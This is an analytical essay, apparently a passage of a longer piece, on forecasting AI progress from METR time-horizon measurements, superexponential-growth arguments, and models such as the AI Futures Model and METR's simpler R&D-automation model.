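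The last two intervals overlap almost completely because the suite was running out of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called it nearly saturated. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR has also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

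Nguyen and Fithian found another problem, this one with shorter tasks. They fitted a flexible curve instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. On their curve, tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. AI crossed that easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which might make recent growth look faster than it was. But growth stayed fast afterwards. The horizon doubled four times in the roughly 14 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, or once every three and a half months. Even the low end of Mythos Preview's interval gives a doubling every four and a half months.

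Mythos Preview was the last model METR placed on this version of the chart. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a larger set of tasks, including some that are more open-ended and some that would take people far longer than any in the old set. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models remained weaker on tasks that need judgement.

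### The plain exponential forecast

The simplest forecast assumes that the doubling time stays constant. Starting from METR's estimate of 16 hours, it takes 3.4 doublings to reach a work-month (about 167 hours) and 7 to reach a work-year (about 2,000 hours). The table counts from May 2026, when METR published the estimate.

| Doubling time | Work-month (167 hours) | Work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
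| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 10 months, March 2027 | 20 months, January 2028 |
| 4 months (roughly the trend since 2023) | 14 months, mid-2027 | 28 months, September 2028 |
| 7 months (trend since 2019) | 24 months, May 2028 | 49 months, June 2030 |

METR's first extrapolation of the seven-month doubling trend put the one-month horizon in 2030. Extrapolating at the same rate now gives 2028, because AI improved faster than the trend in 2025 and early 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes being surprised by this faster progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, already above the long-run trend, which implied less than 20. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours.

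Forecasts depend on the starting point, though less than on how fast task length doubles. The interval for the length of tasks Mythos Preview can complete runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, a span of 2.7 doublings. That is 11 months of progress if task length doubles every four months, and 19 months if it doubles every seven.

METR assumes that the length of tasks AI can complete grows exponentially because an exponential curve fitted models released up to March 2025 far better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve did. It rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. These results don't settle whether growth will speed up later, which the next section covers.

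### How long a horizon remote work requires

Nobody has shown that a horizon of a month, or a year, is the right one for the remote-work threshold. METR's rule about repetition suggests that the horizon should match the longest piece of work in a job that cannot be split into independent parts. A call-centre worker may handle forty calls a day, but each is a separate ten-minute task, so an AI would not need a long horizon to take them. A lawyer preparing a large case, or an engineer responsible for a product, may have to keep track of decisions made a year ago. Since the threshold covers virtually all remote work, when AI reaches it depends on the jobs with the longest tasks. A work-year therefore seems a safer requirement than a work-month. It makes the forecast date 14 months later if the horizon doubles every four months, and 25 months later if it doubles every seven.

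Even a year-long horizon would be ambiguous. A METR researcher who helped devise the method asks what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or with no feedback at all. METR's suite can't settle this, because most human projects that last months are collaborations, while the suite's tasks are all self-contained and involve no back-and-forth with a human.

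### How reliable the AI must be

If reliability is part of being able to do a job, the 50% horizon overstates what AI can do. The METR researcher thinks some work would need a success rate above 98% to be worth automating, particularly if mistakes are serious or hard to spot.

If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, as in the example above, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so AI reaches any given length at 80% two doublings later than at 50%. With four-month doublings, the 50% horizon reaches a work-year in September 2028 and the 80% horizon reaches it in about May 2029. The 99% horizon is 1/99 of the 50% horizon, so it reaches a work-year 6.6 doublings after the 50% horizon does, in late 2030.

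METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% horizon, as the 80% horizon has, but it cannot measure them. According to the same researcher, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, almost all of them free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no AI could score above 98%, so every AI's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

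As on the Remote Labor Index, people may not be able to reach a 99% success rate. METR's contractors failed many attempts, and on some tasks none of them succeeded. Few teams finish 99% of their year-long projects successfully. An 80% success rate may be closer to human performance on long tasks, while short routine jobs such as processing payments need a much higher rate.

The METR researcher warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

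### Whether software tasks stand for other work

METR's tasks are a narrow sample of what people do at a computer. When METR later studied other fields, it found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but horizons for computer tasks that depend on seeing the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly. If that ratio still held, a 16-hour horizon in software would correspond to 10 to 24 minutes of visual work on a screen. With horizons doubling every four months, visual work would then be about two years behind. The ratio comes from 2025 models and may well have shrunk since.

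Some kinds of work may have no horizon to extrapolate. On the Remote Labor Index, success does not fall as projects get longer. OpenAI found something similar on SWE-Lancer, a test made of paid freelance programming jobs. A job's price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs to do it, but price did not correlate with a model's success rate. The METR researcher has no explanation for that result.

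METR's tasks may also be unusually favourable to AI because a program can score them automatically. AI companies use reinforcement learning to train their models on such problems, rewarding the model whenever the program accepts its answer. *How to game the METR plot* observes that many of the longer tasks in the older suite were cybersecurity challenges and machine-learning problems, which tested skills that OpenAI had openly targeted. That suite had only 14 tasks in the range that determined the horizons of the newest models at the time, so solving one or two more could raise a horizon significantly. The critique argues, without accusing the companies of cheating, that METR measures what they are already working on, so the trend may not carry over to anything else. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates the recent acceleration to the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which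 work through a problem at length before answering, and similarly cautions that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

### What happens on less tidy work

METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on the automatic score. In one of its November 2026 tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. However, Newsroom America reports that Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on this work, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

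OpenAI has tested agents on its staff's actual work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's November figures, agents working without help completed 46% of real research tasks of two to four hours. AI can evidently do some tasks that take days and still fail about half of those that take a few hours. The agents completed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a trained model.

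*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with METR's trend in time horizons at 80% success. METR's chart stops at Mythos Preview, so Naam estimates the horizons of later models from their scores on Epoch's general index of AI capability. These estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI's figure would be about 12 minutes.

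A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the gap stayed constant and task length doubled every four months, AI's performance on real office work would trail the benchmark by about 20 months. But some of the gap probably comes from measuring task time in two different ways. METR's contractors know nothing about the project when they start, and METR thinks its timings overstate how long an expert would need. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher an hour, on code they wrote last month, might take a contractor a day.

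The 80% standard may widen the gap further. Naam responds to the objection that some of the tasks were impossible. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible for anyone, no AI could have an 80% horizon. OpenAI's results look odd at the 80% level. If the 46% and the 12 minutes describe similar agents, the 50% horizon is more than ten times as long as the 80% horizon, compared with four times in the worked example. Success on OpenAI's tasks would then depend much less on length than METR's method assumes, and more on the kind of task.

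### The case for keeping the trend

The METR researcher who lists most of these limitations still defends the main result, arguing that the important numbers were always the long-run doubling time and the date of a one-month horizon, not any model's exact score. The tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so timing errors would have to be enormous and grow with task length to change the doubling time much.

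An outside check supports this. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human timings could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would move a forecast by about five months if horizons double every four months. It remains untested whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and could make the doubling time wrong as well.

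Supporters also argue that forecasters have no better alternative. Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally but considers human time the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive. The AI Futures Project called METR's suite "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes this judgement while arguing against the chart's influence. METR's trend goes back to GPT-2, while the Remote Labor Index has barely a year of history.

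Much of the dispute is about whether the gap between tidy software tasks and ordinary work is stable. If it is, forecasters can keep the trend and add a delay, perhaps of two or three years. METR found similar growth rates across different fields, which suggests the gap is stable. Naam argues that it is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If that continued, no fixed delay would be long enough. Four months of data from one company is too little to settle the question, and Matt Putz, one of Kinniment's co-authors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

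## Superexponential progress and the gaps between thresholds

The dates in the previous section assumed that AI's time horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, progress is superexponential, and AI can cross two thresholds in quick succession even if they are far apart in difficulty. Forecasters who agree about today's AI can disagree by decades about later milestones because they make different assumptions about whether the doublings get faster.

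### How the doublings add up

Suppose the first doubling takes a time T, and each later doubling is shorter than the one before by a fraction d. The doublings then take T, T(1 − d), T(1 − d)² and so on, and the first n of them together take

T(1 − (1 − d)ⁿ) / d

As n grows, (1 − d)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even infinitely many doublings take only

T / d

With T at 4 months and d at 0.1, that is 40 months. The time horizon is then infinite, so the AI succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length. If d is zero, every doubling takes T, growth is an ordinary exponential, and the horizon never becomes infinite.

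T/d doesn't include today's horizon or the horizon that a threshold requires. If an AI with a one-minute horizon and an AI with a one-month horizon had the same T and d, their horizons would become infinite on the same day. The formula implies that the horizon would double every second shortly before that day. Developers need weeks or months to train a new model, so the formula can only describe a limited stretch of progress.

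### Two reasons for doublings to get shorter

Later doublings might need less progress than earlier ones, or progress might speed up because AI does more of the research. The AI Futures Project models these as separate effects, and a forecaster can believe in either without the other.

The model separates the two effects by measuring progress in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. The parameter d is the reduction in how much effective compute has to grow for each new doubling. d could be positive even if AI never helped a researcher. If AI made effective compute grow twice as fast, every doubling would take half as long, even if d were zero.

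Effective compute could also grow more slowly. In *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, told Filan (2026) that AI companies cannot keep expanding their computing power and research staff at the present rate into the 2030s. If effective compute grew at half its present pace, each doubling would take twice as long. With d at 0.1, that would offset the shortening accumulated over about seven doublings.

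The next section covers AI speeding up AI research. The arguments below are about whether later doublings are easier in themselves.

### A worked example of a shrinking gap

METR's latest estimate of the best AI's time horizon was 16 hours. Seven doublings would bring it to about one work-year, and fourteen to about 130 work-years. The latter is close to Lifland's estimate of 125 years for an Automated Coder, as quoted by a reader in a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog. The table starts with a doubling time of four months, roughly METR's trend since 2023.

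| Shortening per doubling (d) | From 16 hours to 1 work-year | From 1 to 130 work-years | Until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 months | 28 months | never |
| 1% | 27 months | 25 months | 33 years |
| 5% | 24 months | 17 months | 80 months |
| 10% | 21 months | 10 months | 40 months |
| 15% | 18 months | 6 months | 27 months |

With steady growth from May 2026, AI reaches one work-year in September 2028 and 130 work-years in January 2031. With d at 10%, it reaches these thresholds in February and December 2028. The earlier date moves by seven months and the later one by more than two years, so the gap between them falls from 28 months to 10. Growth with d at 1% is also superexponential, but there are too few doublings for the effect to compound into much, as Lifland told Filan about a case like this.

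Superexponential growth also makes the exact horizon requirement less important. If an Automated Coder needed a horizon a thousand times longer than 130 work-years, reaching it would require ten more doublings. These would take 40 months at a steady pace, but only about six months with d at 10%.

The table also shows why an early arrival at one threshold is evidence of a short wait for the next. Suppose a forecaster cannot decide between steady growth and a d of 10%, and AI then reaches one work-year after 21 months. That fits a d of 10%, so the forecaster should expect a gap nearer 10 months than 28. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt likewise expects a shorter wait for TED-AI than he otherwise would if AI reaches parity in AI research by mid-2028.

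Suppose that an industrial threshold requires the 130-work-year horizon and then an illustrative 24 months of building factories. Some definitions include factories and equipment in the threshold. Greenblatt's milestone for the AI stack and war requires fully autonomous manufacturing and allows only a brief period for repurposing existing robots and factories.

With steady growth, the industrial threshold comes 28 + 24 = 52 months after the one-work-year horizon. With d at 10%, it comes 10 + 24 = 34 months after. That shortens the gap by about a third, compared with nearly two thirds when nothing has to be built. Construction's share of the wait rises from a little under half to 71%. A d of 15% would bring the total to 30 months, but no value of d brings it below the 24 months of construction.

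Companies might start building as soon as AI reaches the one-work-year horizon, without waiting for the research to finish. The gap would then last as long as the slower of research and construction, which is 28 months with steady growth and 24 months with d at 10%. Superexponential progress would therefore shorten the gap by only four months. To shrink it further, AI would have to make construction faster, and an infinite horizon on software tasks does not show that it could.

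### Why the horizon might become infinite

Lifland's main argument assumes that some future AI will be better than the best people at virtually every task, whatever its length. Such an AI would succeed at nearly all of these tasks, so its 50% horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially if developers are to build this AI by any finite date. Lifland adds that a sudden jump from an ordinary exponential to infinity would be odd, so doubling times should start shrinking beforehand.

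In METR's data, this would appear as a flatter curve of AI success against task length. The 50% horizon in minutes is 2^(α/β), where α sets the AI's success rate on one-minute tasks and β is how steeply its odds of success fall as tasks get longer. If β halved and α stayed the same, a horizon of 16 hours (960 minutes) would grow to 960² minutes, which is 15,360 hours, or more than seven work-years. As β approached zero, the horizon would go to infinity. Lifland expects the curve to flatten as AI gets better at long tasks, but told Filan that this may not be happening yet.

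Greenblatt bases his case on error recovery, because an AI that keeps noticing and repairing its own mistakes has no limit on the length of task it can complete. But superexponential growth needs more than a gradual fall in uncaught mistakes. Suppose an AI has a 4.2% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work, which gives it a horizon of 16 hours. Catching half of these mistakes would raise the horizon to about 32 hours, and catching 99% would raise it to about 1,600. Each halving of the uncaught mistakes doubles the horizon, so if they halve at regular intervals, the horizon grows at an ordinary exponential rate.

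Repeated checking could make progress more abrupt. Suppose that repairing a fault creates half a new fault on average. A project with 100 faults has 50 after one round of repairs, 25 after two, and fewer than one after seven. A project with 1,000 faults needs only about three more rounds. But if each repair creates 1.2 new faults, 100 faults become 120, then 144, and keep growing. A small improvement could take an AI from just above one new fault per repair to just below. Project length would then stop being much of an obstacle, provided the AI can find its faults.

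*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* predicts ordinary exponential growth if random errors hold AI back, and superexponential growth if the obstacle is its limited ability to see solutions to hard problems. It is hard to tell which is the obstacle now.

Another argument is that each further increase in task length requires fewer new skills. Lifland compares going from one-minute to five-minute tasks with going from 100-year to 500-year tasks. Both are fivefold increases, but the short tasks differ in the knowledge they need, while anyone who could manage a century of work would already know how to plan, correct errors and change course. These skills also help at many points within a single task. Lifland admits having had trouble stating this argument rigorously.

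Which gaps between thresholds shorten depends partly on the task length at which longer projects stop requiring new skills. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt guessed that this length is a few months for people. On this guess, someone who can do a project of a few months has the skills for one of a few years, but the skills for a week's work aren't enough for a project of several months. He expected AI to reach this point later than people do. If he is right, much of the growth up to a work-month could be an ordinary exponential, and superexponential growth would mostly shorten the gaps after that.

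### Objections

*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* says the argument from infinity begs the question. If AI could become superhuman at tasks of every length only through superexponential growth, the lack of such growth might mean only that current methods won't get there. The objection is sound. Lifland's argument links the belief that developers will soon build such an AI to the belief that growth will be superexponential, and someone who doubts the first can reject both. The paper still considers it plausible that horizons will grow faster than exponentially within five years, but mainly because of the argument about skills.

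A superhuman AI might also have a very long but finite horizon. A physicist who reads the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that a software engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career on software engineering does about ten years of it in a lifetime. An AI that could reliably do ten-year tasks would already surpass any one person. Chess programs likewise kept improving long after they beat every human player, but their skill is still finite.

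Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the group's forecasters, answered with a toy model in which performance on a task rises linearly with time spent. The AI starts ahead because it knows more, but people gain more per hour, and the AI's horizon is the time at which they catch up. If the AI starts 16 points ahead and gains 1 point an hour while people gain 2, they catch up after 16 hours. If the AI gains 1.5 points an hour, they catch up after 32 hours, and at 1.75 points, after 64. Each doubling of the horizon takes half as much improvement as the last, and if the AI gains 2 points an hour, people never catch up.

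The physicist replied that performance does not rise in a straight line, since more computing time brings AI smaller and smaller gains until it reaches a ceiling. Kokotajlo agreed that straight lines were too simple but found that curved versions of the model led to the same qualitative conclusion. The toy model shows how steady improvement could produce an accelerating horizon, but not that AI is improving in this way.

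Kokotajlo also accepted that it was reasonable to assume ordinary exponential growth and a lower requirement for an Automated Coder. The physicist suspects that a one-month horizon at 80% reliability might be enough. On the previous section's assumptions, that is about 5.4 doublings away, and if each doubling takes four months, AI would get there in early 2028. A d of 10% and a requirement of 130 work-years give a later date, December 2028. We therefore can't infer much about a forecaster's date from their belief about d unless we also know the horizon they think is needed.

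The argument about skills is based on people and may not carry over to AI. Employers use week-long work trials to choose people for jobs that last years, because people who do well in the trial usually do well in the job. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* notes that AI can already pass many such trials but can do far fewer of the jobs. AI that could do a real week of work might well manage a year's work one week at a time. But test tasks are tidier than real ones, so by the time AI can do a real week of work, its measured horizon may already be several months.

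### What the past trend can show

The measured trend long looked like an ordinary exponential. In 2025, Greenblatt thought an exponential still fitted well after many doublings, and that the faster growth that year might be a one-time jump. He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years. He gave a 10% to 15% chance that superexponential growth would make doublings twice as fast as that before AI reached 80% reliability on one-month tasks. Kokotajlo gave about 35%.

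Growth then beat the 170-day forecast, but a faster pace does not necessarily keep getting faster. We can test a d of 10% by running the formula backwards. The horizon doubled about fourteen times between a few seconds in 2019 and 16 hours in 2026. If the latest doubling time is four months and each doubling had been 10% shorter than the one before, those fourteen doublings would have taken about ten years, but they took about seven. A d of 5% or 6% fits better, but so does steady growth with doublings of about six months followed by a faster spell. The data therefore fit very different forecasts.

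Lifland doesn't rely much on the data either. He told Filan that his belief in eventual superexponential growth is "not really sensitive" to past measurements. The original model, published with the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, used a d of 10% because that seemed roughly reasonable, and gave superexponential growth a weight of 45%. The weight is now 90%, with a wide spread of values for d. To choose these values, Lifland wrote down how hard various jumps in task length seemed, without checking what d they implied, and then fitted the formula to these estimates. He also gave some consideration to how well the values fit past data.

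Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the same history and put the infinite horizon in 2045. Lifland agreed that the problem was unavoidable until forecasters found a trend that more of them would extrapolate the same way. Writing the answers down first keeps forecasters from adjusting the estimate to produce a particular date, but the estimate is still a guess about tasks that nobody has given to an AI.

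### Greenblatt's large software projects

By early 2026, Greenblatt thought he had seen superexponential growth on software tasks that don't require new ideas and that an AI can check easily and cheaply. He estimated that, as of 1 March, the best public models had a 50% horizon of between one month and several years on such tasks, when spending about as much as it would cost to have a person do them. This was about 20 times their horizon on METR's suite, while he had expected about four times.

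He based this partly on the large software projects mentioned in the first section. He thought these would take people 3 to 30 years, and the agents did up to about a year's work on them. One of the programs came close to or beat a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and missing features. Claude had also written a C compiler almost entirely by itself. The agents got this far by writing a set of tests and then changing the program to pass more of them. When an agent made a bad decision, a failed test usually exposed it, which allowed the kind of error recovery that could make task length unimportant.

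The same agents did much worse when they needed good ideas. On a difficult AI research task, where earlier work had already made most of the easy improvements, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. Greenblatt found that they chose poor ideas, spent time on small adjustments and waited idly for experiments to finish. The task was also easy to check, so easy checking was not enough for the agents to do well.

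A factor of 20 is consistent with ordinary exponential growth. It is about 4.3 doublings, so if the horizon on easily checked tasks doubled every four months, like METR's, it would be 17 months ahead of METR's. To show acceleration, we would need measurements of the same kind of task at several dates, and Greenblatt's estimate for March spans a factor of more than 20. He infers acceleration from how quickly these abilities appeared and from the argument about error recovery.

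Greenblatt's forecasts for two reliability levels also suggest that these tasks are hard for reasons other than their length. He expected the 50% horizon to reach years or decades by the end of 2026, but the 90% horizon to reach only hours or days. If fatal mistakes occurred at random at a constant rate, the 90% horizon would be about a seventh of the 50% horizon. His forecasts instead differ by a factor of hundreds, which suggests that some tasks contain an obstacle AI can't get past, and that it can work on the rest for a very long time. Greenblatt attributes most failures to differences between tasks.

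A commenter on the post argued that these projects only look long, because they divide easily into short ones. Someone who knew little about the project could pick one failing test, look at how the original software behaved and fix the problem. A large team might complete the whole project this way, even if each person stayed for only a few days, though the team's code would probably be as low in quality as the AI's. The commenter proposed measuring how long each person would need to stay, and guessed that it might be a few days or a week for these projects.

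Greenblatt agreed that the horizon could well be a few days on that measure, and METR's rule that repeating a task doesn't make it longer supports the commenter. But Greenblatt pointed out that a horizon of a week would then mean more than it does on METR's scale, since many agents could divide up a large project. His results are strong evidence that AI can do very large amounts of work of this kind, and weaker evidence that it can complete a long project that can't be divided up.

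Remote work includes many tasks besides easily checked software. Greenblatt estimated that horizons on random tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, with no sign that this gap was growing quickly. He also thinks that AI's judgement is improving much more slowly than its general agentic ability. The remote-work threshold covers virtually all remote work, so AI can't reach it until it can do the tasks on which it improves slowest, even if its horizon on easily checked software is already rising rapidly towards infinity. The shortening may come first inside AI companies, whose projects are probably short and easy to divide.

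### How far the assumption moves the dates

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* reports that changing d alone in the AI Futures Project's model can move the date of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In an earlier note, METR (2026) accepts that the horizon will eventually grow superexponentially, but warns that there is little data on how strongly.

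Twenty-one years is far more than the two years between the rows for 0 and 10% in the worked example. The example keeps effective compute growing at today's pace, while in the model the growth of computing power and research staff slows. If AI still needs many doublings when that happens, they take much longer than four months each. With a high d, AI passes the threshold before the slowdown. The model also allows for each doubling being harder than the one before, which pushes the date later.

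The AI Futures Project named this disagreement as one of the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons. Its mid-2026 update added two other methods of forecasting when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It now gives most weight to uplift, whose growth it expects to be closer to exponential, so d matters less. All three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, but the same forecasters chose the inputs for each and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

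METR's simpler model leaves out superexponential horizon growth, and its median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is still 2032. In this model, AI takes over a growing share of the research and speeds up the rest. Thomas Kwa, who built the model in about 15 hours, describes its inputs as educated guesses, and automating 99% of AI research is a different milestone from an Automated Coder. But the result suggests that AI could automate most AI research by the early 2030s even if long tasks never become easier in themselves.

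## Forecasting through the automation of AI research

METR's 2032 estimate is for AI research, not for remote work in general. Many forecasters first estimate when AI could take over coding and research inside AI companies, and then how much longer it would need to learn everyone else's job. They do this partly because the longest record of AI ability comes from software tasks, and partly because past trends mostly reflect the pace of human researchers. If AI takes over the research, later milestones will arrive at a different pace, and a forecaster who extrapolates from today's pass rate on freelance projects could predict them years too late.

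Older models based their forecasts on the human brain. Cotra's 2020 report estimated the computation needed to train a brain-like system and gave a median date of 2050. A later model by Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up its own development and gave 2040. The AI Futures Project notes that with newer data, Davidson's model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, because computing power and algorithms both improved faster than expected.

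### The AI Futures Model stage by stage

The AI Futures Model simulates a leading AI company with human researchers and engineers, AI agents that do some of their work, and computing power for training models and running experiments. Together these produce better algorithms, though each improvement is harder to find than the last. Better algorithms and more training computation both raise effective compute, which determines how capable the company's AI is. More capable AI does more of the research, which speeds up further improvements to the algorithms. The group runs the simulation many times with different guesses for the inputs and uses the spread of results as its forecast.

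The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that, working alone, would be as productive as the company's engineers working without AI. As AI improves, the share of coding tasks it can do follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105% by default. A share above 100% is meaningless, but a curve that levelled off at exactly 100% would never reach it, so people would always remain better at some coding tasks. The AI Futures Project finds that unrealistic.

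After that, faster coding helps less and less, because every experiment needs chips and the company has a limited number. Further progress depends mostly on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Lifland's median estimate is that an experiment chosen by a top researcher is worth four times as much as one chosen by a median researcher. An AI whose taste improved from median to top level would therefore get about four times as much out of the same chips. The second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), whose taste matches the best human's and which makes human researchers obsolete.

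In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves until it reaches TED-AI and then superintelligence. How quickly this happens depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. In the December 2025 version, with median inputs, it did not, so with no extra chips each doubling of the research speed-up would have taken 20% longer than the one before. But in 38% of the simulations, the doublings got faster. According to Lifland, the speed at which taste improves is by far the most important input at this stage. If Kokotajlo adopted Lifland's April estimate of that speed and changed nothing else, the model's time from Automated Coder to superintelligence would rise from 1 year to 1.75 years.

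### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The model requires an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, which nobody can measure directly. The group first estimated this by guessing the METR time horizon an Automated Coder would need and extending the trend to that point. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and cut the required horizon, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. These changes helped move the median date more than a year earlier.

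Lifland found that changing Kokotajlo's doubling time from 4 months to 4.5 delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by four months. Raising the required horizon from one year to Lifland's 125 years then delayed it by another 14 months. The required horizon is therefore the bigger source of disagreement, and it is also harder to check.

The August 2026 version added a method based on revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's general index of AI capability, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters extend this relationship until revenue reaches the level they would expect of a company that had just built an Automated Coder. They had to guess that level, because no company has ever had one. They also expected growth to slow, so their median inputs were for revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year. Revenue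 is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers instead of training models.

### Working through the uplift method

The forecasters favour extrapolating coding uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies programmers' speed. An uplift of 1x means no change, so they track uplift minus 1, the extra output that AI adds, and assume it doubles at regular intervals.

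Kokotajlo's median inputs in August were a present coding uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20x when the Automated Coder arrives. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from mid-August 2026, that puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028. The table gives the results for other starting points and for a doubling time of 3.5 months.

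| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 33 months, May 2029 | 23 months, July 2028 |
| 2x | 21 months, May 2028 | 15 months, November 2027 |
| 4x | 13 months, September 2027 | 9 months, May 2027 |

The 4x comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, and the 1.2x is the top of the range of uplifts found in a METR study, 1.04x to 1.2x. Both are probably biased. METR thinks its result is too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to join the study. The Anthropic figure is probably too high because staff were estimating how much their own product helped them. Kokotajlo's 2x lies between the two and takes into account Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole.

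The doubling time also comes from Anthropic's surveys. Staff reported a median uplift of 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and an average of 4x with Mythos Preview seven months later. The extra output (uplift minus 1) grew from 0.25 to 3, or 3.6 doublings, one every two months. Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-run trend in capability, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Errors would cancel if staff exaggerated the extra output by the same proportion both times, but the earlier survey covered only 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent, who may not answer as other staff would. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly because Lifland and Greenblatt both sensed slower growth.

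Epoch AI looked for uplift in the finished code of 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long each change would have taken an engineer without AI. By these estimates, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2% a year earlier. The earlier figure is based on only about 100 working days. The share was nearer 1% for the rest of 2025, so most of the rise came in 2026. This is good evidence that uplift is growing, but it doesn't show whether uplift is 1.2x or 4x. Epoch treats the estimated hours as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something else.

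Changing the required uplift has little effect on the forecast. The full model gives 32x at the Automated Coder instead of 20x, and using that figure would add only three and a half months at the slower rate. A reader of the August update raised a deeper problem: no amount of uplift shows that AI can work without people. Suppose an engineer has to make one decision that takes up 1% of every project, and AI does the rest almost instantly. The engineer becomes nearly 100 times as fast, but the AI still can't finish a project alone. Uplift could then pass 20x long before a company would choose to lose its engineers. The method works only if AI learns to do the last tasks that need people soon after it learns the others, which the forecasters have assumed but not observed.

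### METR's simpler model

By METR's count, the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa's model for METR has eight and treats coding and research taste as a single kind of work. METR writes it as two equations. The first gives the rate at which software efficiency, S, improves:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The equation divides L by 1 − f because people work only on the tasks AI can't do. If AI does half the tasks, labour is twice as productive, and if it does 99%, labour is 100 times as productive. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra computing power help, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find.

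The second equation gives the automated share:

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

C × S is effective compute, E is the amount at which AI can do half the tasks, and σ is an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it. The parameter v sets how much automation each gain in capability brings. Kwa's range for v implies that effective compute must grow by a factor of 4.5 to 67 to raise automation from 50% to 73%.

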